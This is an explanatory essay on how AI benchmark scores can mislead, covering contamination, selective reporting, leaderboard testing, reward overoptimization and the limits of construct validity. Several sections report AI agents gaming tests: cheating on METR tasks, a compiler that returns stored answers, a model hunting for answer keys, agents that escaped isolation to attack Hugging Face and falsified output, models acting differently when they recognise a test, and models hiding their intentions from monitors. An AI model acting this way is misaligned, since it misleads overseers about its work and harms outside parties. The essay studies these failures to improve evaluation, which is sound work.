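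*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that test questions leaked into four public base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in order, with the reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the answer all matched the original.

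They then recalculated each model's average on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but this doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four. It could probably have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them, and its adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7% is far too low to be a sensible estimate of its programming ability. The adjustment can also leave a score too high, because a model may have seen questions that it doesn't recite.

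*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that shows how much leaked questions can raise scores. It compares three ways of training the same small model. With 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%, so in this case training on far more clean data raised scores more than training on the test questions did.

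Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training data, so they must infer contamination from how the model behaves. One method hides part of a test question and asks the model to guess it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. However, a model can sometimes guess the hidden part from a pattern in the question, even if it never saw the question in training. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable.

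### Measuring the effect with parallel tests

An evaluator can also write a new test of the same kind and compare the scores. This measures how much the original scores are inflated without requiring proof that particular questions leaked. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems.

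In a 2026 comparison, *Benchleaking* found larger drops in programming. It tested two recent models on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks created partly because the older SWE-bench family was contaminated, according to VentureBeat. It also tested them on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

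The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points may come from training on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, which the researchers call benchmaxxing. But the changed tasks may also be harder, because an agent can forget an added requirement such as lowercase filenames. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because it includes no model from before DeepSWE existed.

Some evidence also suggests that Kimi-K3.1-Pro had seen hidden test material. One command-line task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, the model included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which the instructions don't mention. A musician could guess roughly what these ranges would be, so this example alone is weak evidence. But an automatic judge also found apparent hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its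 predecessor. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker found that a Kimi K3.1 model kept following such rules even when an edited task contradicted them, which is much harder to explain as guessing.

Training a model on tasks similar to those in a test can be legitimate. GSM8K and MATH both come with separate training questions, which Lambert describes as high-quality data, and a developer who wants a model to be good at mathematics has good reason to use them. But after that training, a high score on the matching test questions is weaker evidence that the model can solve other kinds of problems.

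### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can mislead readers even if every published score is accurate. According to Lambert, AI companies work to raise their scores on about 50 prioritised evaluations and report only some of them. They don't disclose which public benchmarks they used during development and which they held back.

Suppose two models are equally good on 50 benchmarks, and each score has one point of random error. If one developer publishes only the ten benchmarks where its model does best against its rival, its model will appear to lead by almost two points on average. Lambert advises treating a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements as noise.

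### Private variants on a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and didn't have to publish all the results.

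Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that one provider tested 27 variants before making one model public, which ranked second.

To see how much luck could affect a rating, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can still benefit from this noise by testing many models and publishing only the best score. The intervals imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 20 points too high.

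The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes come in. For example, if a bias of 20 points came from 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 unbiased votes would cut it to about 7. If more than 10 variants had been under test at once, LMArena planned to label the model's rating provisional until the model had 2,000 votes after its release.

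LMArena seems right that the advantage a model gets from being selected for a lucky score fades if people keep voting on that model. It also argues that helping companies find their best model is good. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in what voters like. More votes wouldn't remove that part, and shouldn't, but they wouldn't show whether the version voters prefer is better for other users.

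Another advantage is access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, by Singh and colleagues' estimate. Users often repeat one another's questions, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. (The two sides also dispute the share of open models, but mostly because they define "open" differently. The paper's figures of 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.)

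Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up none, 30% and 70% of the training mix. These versions beat a rival on 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of prompts, respectively, from ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. Their MMLU scores did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). LMArena notes that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show that a real Arena rating would rise as much.

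The flat MMLU scores don't rule out a real improvement either. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, while the Arena data may have taught the model to write better answers. Testing it on new prompts from people who don't use the Arena would have been more informative.

Both sides had something at stake. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

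### Optimising against a learned scorer

In training, the scorer is often a reward model, which learns from examples to predict which answers people prefer and can score far more answers than people could. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) investigated what happens when developers optimise too hard for such a score. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to produce "gold" scores, trained smaller proxy reward models on those scores, and then optimised a language model against a proxy.

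The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. When the researchers optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy liked best, the gold score roughly followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gains. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). A developer who saw only the proxy score could not tell that the gold score had passed its peak.

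Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers are often long, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. They also warn that their curves may not apply to more capable models, which might manipulate the scorer.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a theoretical paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which concludes that the penalty doesn't solve the problem if the scorer's errors have thick tails. For example, suppose normal answers score about 1, but one nonsensical answer scores 1,000. A model that gives the nonsensical answer once in 100 tries raises its average score to about 11, while 99% of its behaviour stays the same.

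### When higher scores mean better models

Training for a score can also produce real ability, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the studies of contamination. On the newly written school mathematics problems, the leading models showed little or no sign of overfitting. Even the most overfitted model families showed strong signs of general mathematical reasoning. On MaxxBench, both models kept more than 80% of their original scores after the tasks changed.

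Similarly, on FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI hadn't seen than on those it had. The most effective way for developers to get a high score on a large and varied test may be to make the model better at the subject, as in the experiment with 1.2 million clean examples.

Goodhart's law is compatible with real improvement, because a score can exaggerate a gain that is still large. Neither the law nor a rising score is enough to show whether a particular gain is real.

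### Transfer to held-out tests

Evaluators can find out by measuring how much of the gain transfers to a held-out test, which neither the developer nor the model has seen. They need results from an earlier model as well, in case the new test is harder. Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60% | 52% |
| Later model | 80% | 67% |

The later model scores 13 points lower on the new test than on the old one, but the earlier model also drops by 8 points, so much of the drop is probably due to harder questions rather than overfitting. The later model gained 20 points over the earlier one on the old test and 15 on the new one, so 75% of the gain transferred. The earlier model should ideally date from before the old test was public, or its own score may be inflated too.

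Small tests make this estimate unreliable. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of two points, the five-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of four points, so it could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions for both models helps because some of the error cancels.

What the evaluator wants to claim determines how different the new test should be. Changing the numbers in old questions can reveal memorised answers, but showing that a system can do useful programming requires evidence from real projects, such as METR's study of whether maintainers would accept code that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

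A test also stops being held out once developers use it to choose between models. If a company picks the best of 20 versions by their scores on the new test, the winner's score will be inflated too, and measuring it accurately will require new questions.

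## When the tested system games the test

Developers game a benchmark through the way they train models, choose between them and publish results. An agent can also game a test during the run, by finding a way to get the score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the developer may not have intended it. Writing new questions stops a model from benefiting from memorised answers, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking, because an agent that has found a weakness in a scorer can use it on any question the scorer marks.

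Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including successful cheating.

What counts as cheating isn't always obvious. For instance, the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 used in the flight-booking test helped the customer. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. If the task doesn't state those constraints, somebody has to judge what its writers expected.

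### Three time horizons for one model

In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it found hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on Sol alone.

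Sol's estimated 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that Sol completes within the rules? |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does Sol do in the runs where it doesn't cheat? |
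| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks that Sol can pass by any route? |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If it had worked honestly in the four runs where it cheated, it might have completed none or all of them, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

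METR usually counts cheating as failure. This suits an employer who would reject work done by cheating, but it underrates a model that could have done some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives a fair estimate of ability only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could do honestly as on tasks it couldn't. Rogero reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, leaving out these runs mostly removes attempts that would probably have failed, which makes the model look too good. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

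Counting cheating as success measures how well Sol can get a passing mark, which may matter to someone checking whether a scorer is secure. But an estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure.

The difference between horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours may come from very few tasks. On the kind of curve METR uses, with a slope of b = 1, a horizon of 11.3 hours implies 41% success on 16-hour tasks, and 270 hours implies 94%. METR has five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so a system would pass about two of them at the lower horizon and nearly all at the higher one.

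The rule for scoring cheating also changes how models rank. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares Sol with Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol ranks behind Mythos Preview if cheating counts as failure, and probably far ahead if it counts as success.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research.

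OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that the review was for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions because of it. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Sol wasn't the first model whose cheating affected METR's results. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. If an agent passes half of such tasks and 16% of its passes involve cheating, it passes 42% of them without cheating.

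### Gaming or inability?

METR has to look for cheating in the records of each run. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, try to measure it by comparing two test scores. Each of their 30 tasks asks an agent to write a program, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a description and a set of visible tests, which check features one at a time. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables and group the results, while a hidden test can require both in one query. The gap is

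Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In most set-ups, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with the size of the program. For every tenfold increase in code, Zhao and colleagues give the increase in the gap as 28 percentage points in one place and about 27 in another. The 27 points refer to the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, so the average gap may grow more slowly. At that rate, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the parser. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any particular run.

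Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but it doesn't measure only reward hacking. An agent may also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones because it can't build the whole program. Similarly, a language student may do well on vocabulary and grammar tests without cheating and still be unable to hold a conversation.

Much of Zhao and colleagues' own evidence points to inability. Weaker models had larger gaps, and when the researchers inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common fault was that agents had written features that worked separately but couldn't share information, which the researchers accept is not deliberate gaming.

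They also tried showing agents tests of combined features. This should have closed much of the gap if agents had neglected the combinations only because the visible tests didn't check them. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though each of that task's 11 hidden tests is worth 9 points. On a compiler task, where the program translates code into instructions a computer can run, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, probably because the combinations were hard to build.

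A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also arise without any gaming of the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 built another compiler under human supervision, and nobody optimised it for SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The tests used during its development never checked for this.

Some runs did involve plain gaming. In one attempt at the compiler task, an agent produced a program that only returned stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software directing the agent selected the stored-answer program because it scored higher on the visible tests, so the gaming resulted partly from how people had set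 up the search.

The hidden score is more useful to users, whatever caused the gap. But a developer needs to know the cause to decide whether to fix the tests or improve the model. One way to find out would be to have the same agent write the program without seeing the visible tests. If its hidden score rose, seeing those tests had probably made its program worse. If the score stayed the same or fell, the agent probably couldn't have done much better.

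The same ambiguity makes it harder to tell whether more capable models game tests more. Rogero finds the evidence mixed. SpecBench found smaller gaps for stronger models, but a report by the software company Cursor generally found more gaming among stronger models, except for GPT models. Another benchmark also found more gaming among stronger models, except for Claude models. SpecBench's result may differ partly because its measure counts a weak model's inability as gaming.

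### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

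In ExploitGym, each task was to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. Some of the weaknesses turned out not to be exploitable, which the developers hadn't intended, so many of the agents had tasks they could pass only by fooling the scorer.

The attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that agents gave this reason most often in their written reasoning. He also says the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

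The agents had already found a way to produce answers that would pass, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. They therefore spent much of their effort trying to make the answers look legitimate. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified output, though every case they saw was small. Expecting a check on their methods didn't stop these agents from gaming the test, and it gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence.

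The investigation had considerable limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, covered mainly one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

Faulty tasks are common in benchmarks, as the SWE-bench audits showed. An impossible question in a written exam usually just lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, but an impossible task given to agents with many tools and a lot of time can also reward whichever agent finds a way around it.

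### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. OpenAI found that as training went on, its models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen, even though the training was meant to improve their capabilities. This happened in capability tests and games as well as in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

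A model that recognizes it is taking a capability test can use that knowledge to cheat. Rogero describes an Anthropic analysis of runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen.

In tests of behaviour, awareness can make a model act differently from how it would in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate A when it recognises a test and at rate B when it doesn't. If it thinks it is being tested in a share w of cases, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

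wA + (1 − w)B

Models usually note that they are being tested much more often in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models, published in November. In 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in a safety test, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. In comparable real programming work, they did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases.

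A small experiment suggests that A and B can also differ greatly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

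If A = 7%, B = 34%, and w is at the midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges (about 70% in tests and 14% in use), the model would misbehave in 15% of test cases but 30% of cases in use. These numbers come from different companies' models, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't estimate any real model's behaviour. If A and B were equal, the model's awareness wouldn't affect the result.

Models can also do worse in a test than in real use, as all six did in OpenAI's study, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether models respected warnings. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed this correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warnings for an attack. What a model believed the test was measuring seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested.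 The researchers caution that six models are a small sample and that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research, Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them and not mentioned it.

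Anthropic tries to get around this by examining signals inside the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator reviews each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal states. A judge then scores how clearly awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. Claude Mythos 5.2's scores reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, cheema argues, readers can't tell how to adjust their confidence in the company's safety tests.

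### Ways to reduce gaming

Asking the model not to cheat is the simplest remedy, but it had little effect in METR's 2025 experiments. Rogero reports that the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt said "Please do not cheat." The model cheated in 95% of runs when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

Hidden tests catch an agent that has fitted its work to the visible ones, as they did with the fake compiler. They can still miss errors that nobody thought to test for, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct. The tests also have to stay hidden, and Sol learned something about them in one of METR's tasks.

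Evaluators can keep the scorer and the answers where the agent can't reach or alter them, but many benchmarks haven't done this well. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with an automatic tool, which got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. Repairs then cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four of the benchmarks. Keeping the scorer and answers separate from the agent is harder when a realistic task needs internet access or shared software. It also doesn't help if the tests are too weak, because an agent can then pass with poor work without touching the scorer.

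Reviewing the records of each run can reveal cheating that the scorer missed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways of finding suspicious runs. On tasks without a maximum score, reviewers looked for unusually high results. On pass-or-fail tasks, where a cheat scores no higher than an honest success, METR had another model flag possible cases. Both methods produced a large number of false alarms.

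False alarms can outnumber real cases when cheating is rare. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of cheating in code on which GPT-5.2 detected 63% of cases. Suppose a reviewer with that detection rate examines 1,000 runs, of which 50 involve cheating, and also flags 10% of the honest runs. It will flag about 32 real cases and 95 honest runs, and miss about 18 cases. People then have to check every flag, and they can be wrong too. peralice at first took some flags on Fable 5.2's runs for false alarms, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions.

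Reviewers often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Rogero reports that penalising any mention of cheating in this reasoning can teach models to hide their intentions and go on cheating. METR regards OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning as a good sign. It also warns that a future model with far fewer detected problems might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

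Realistic tasks make it harder for a model to tell a test from ordinary work. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead of the earlier one. But according to OpenAI, as reported by Infobae, a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and even replayed conversations can reveal the test if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

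Realistic samples also have to be large. Transformer reports that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. An evaluator would need to sample about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for failures. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it can't give every model the same tasks, and some failures are discovered only after they have done harm. Outsiders are also beginning to examine OpenAI's tests. Transluce, a research organisation, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks checking how well the company's internal evaluations capture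 deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

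## What a score supports about ability, use and safety

Even if nobody games a test, its score only describes how a system did on the questions it answered. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 1,000 exam-style questions on tax law, and an accountancy firm wants to know whether its staff would make fewer mistakes with the model's help. To get from the score to an answer, the firm has to make three inferences:

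1. From the items to the task: the model would correctly answer about 90% of other questions of this kind.
2. From the task to the ability: a model that answers such questions can work out how tax law applies to a client.
3. From the ability to results in use: accountants who use the model will file more accurate returns.

Each step from a good exam score to better tax returns needs its own evidence. From another 10,000 exam questions, the firm would learn almost exactly how well the model answers exam questions, but not whether it would notice that a client's records leave out a rental flat. An evaluator could test that by giving it untidy records with known omissions. Even a model that notices every omission may not improve the firm's returns, because the accountants may ignore its warnings or stop checking the rest of its work. To find out whether it does, the firm would have to give the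 model to randomly chosen accountants and compare their errors with those of colleagues without it.

It also helps to define an ability before testing it. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish a broad concept, an exact definition of it, an instrument such as a set of questions, and the resulting measurements. They observe that machine learning researchers often appear to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. For example, evaluators can't check whether exam questions cover knowledge of tax law until they have decided whether that knowledge includes noticing missing records.

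### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they say and also depends on memory and attention. A test of an AI system records performance. The second link in the chain is an inference from performance to competence, and it can overestimate or underestimate competence. The lookup table for three-digit multiplication performs perfectly without competence in mathematics, while a competent model may perform badly because of poor elicitation.

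*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well the model would do with larger numbers.

A model that fails to multiply larger numbers may still have learned the method, since people who can do long multiplication also make more slips when the numbers are longer. An evaluator could check how accuracy changes with the length of the numbers. If a model has an independent 1% chance of a slip at each step, its accuracy should fall gradually, to about 90% on problems with 10 steps and 37% on problems with 100. A sudden drop just beyond the lengths common in its training data would suggest that it never learned a general method.

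### How often benchmark designers provide evidence

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how researchers justify their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, published between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts then read these papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Their main counts include:

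| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Takes all its items from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence that it measures what it is meant to | 53.4% |

Even where papers gave definitions, Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of them as definitions of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% is also generous, because it includes papers that only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

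These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers both read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops too early to include benchmarks built from paid work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which address the lack of real-world tasks.

### Why no benchmark can stand for general ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that better design can't turn a fixed dataset into a measure of general ability. The title refers to a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

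Their two main cases are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of tests of English. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. But GLUE's designers chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing. All the chosen tasks involve classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. A model that scores well can do those tasks, but nobody had derived the list from a theory of what understanding a language requires.

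ImageNet's pictures have a similar problem, since about 45% came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues cite research that found Hindi searches would have produced very different pictures, even for everyday words such as "spice".

They also object to averaging scores across tasks, and quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff to explain why. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat needs 99% or more. A model that gains five points on irises and loses five on mushrooms keeps the same average.

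A finite test can still be informative. An opinion poll of 1,000 people can describe a whole country quite well because pollsters can draw names at random from a nearly complete list of voters. Benchmark designers can't sample tasks this way because nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence, or an agreed way to weight them. Adding more tasks makes a benchmark broader but doesn't solve this problem.

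The objection is much weaker against claims about a defined group of tasks. An evaluator could list all the expense claims a university received last year, test a model on 300 chosen at random, and estimate its success rate on the rest. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks like this. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing one part of it to see what changes.

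### Ranking models with imperfect tests

Developers and customers often only need to know which of two models is better, and an imperfect test can help with that. Suppose that, across many models, test scores have a correlation of 0.9 with an ability, and the ability has a correlation of 0.7 with results in use. If the test predicts results only through that ability, scores and results have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. When both follow bell curves and have correlation r, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models also gives better results is

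1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.63, a customer who picks the higher-scoring of two models will choose correctly about 72% of the time, and more often if the scores are far apart.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how correlations can show whether benchmarks measure the same thing. Scores on several mathematics tests should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Only 35.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with a comparison to other benchmarks that measure something similar.

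Recent results give some support to the idea that different tests rank models in the same order. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4, on OSWorld 2.0 and, in the Standard harness, on ARC-AGI-3, with leads ranging from 7 to 55 points. But rankings can differ even within a single test, and in E-Commerce Bench Sol ranked differently on profit than on fraud.

Astra is a newer and stronger model from the same company, so its consistent lead isn't surprising. Training a model with more data and computing power usually improves it at nearly everything, so scores can rise together even if the tests measure quite different abilities. A consistent lead is good enough for choosing a general assistant, but it is weak evidence that a particular benchmark measures, say, legal reasoning.

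Correlations across all models also overstate how well a test separates the best ones, which are the models most customers choose between. If scores and results have a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of models, it falls to about 0.32 among models whose scores are a quarter as spread out, assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, researchers have tested the last link of the chain directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with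 their safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of 77 did so with models (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without them (6.6%).

Models from the same period had looked more impressive on written tests, though not on all of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes results for o3, one of the models in the trial. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, o3 had the highest score, and every model beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, o3 again scored highest of the models but was below the median expert's 42%.

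The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with models got further on most intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

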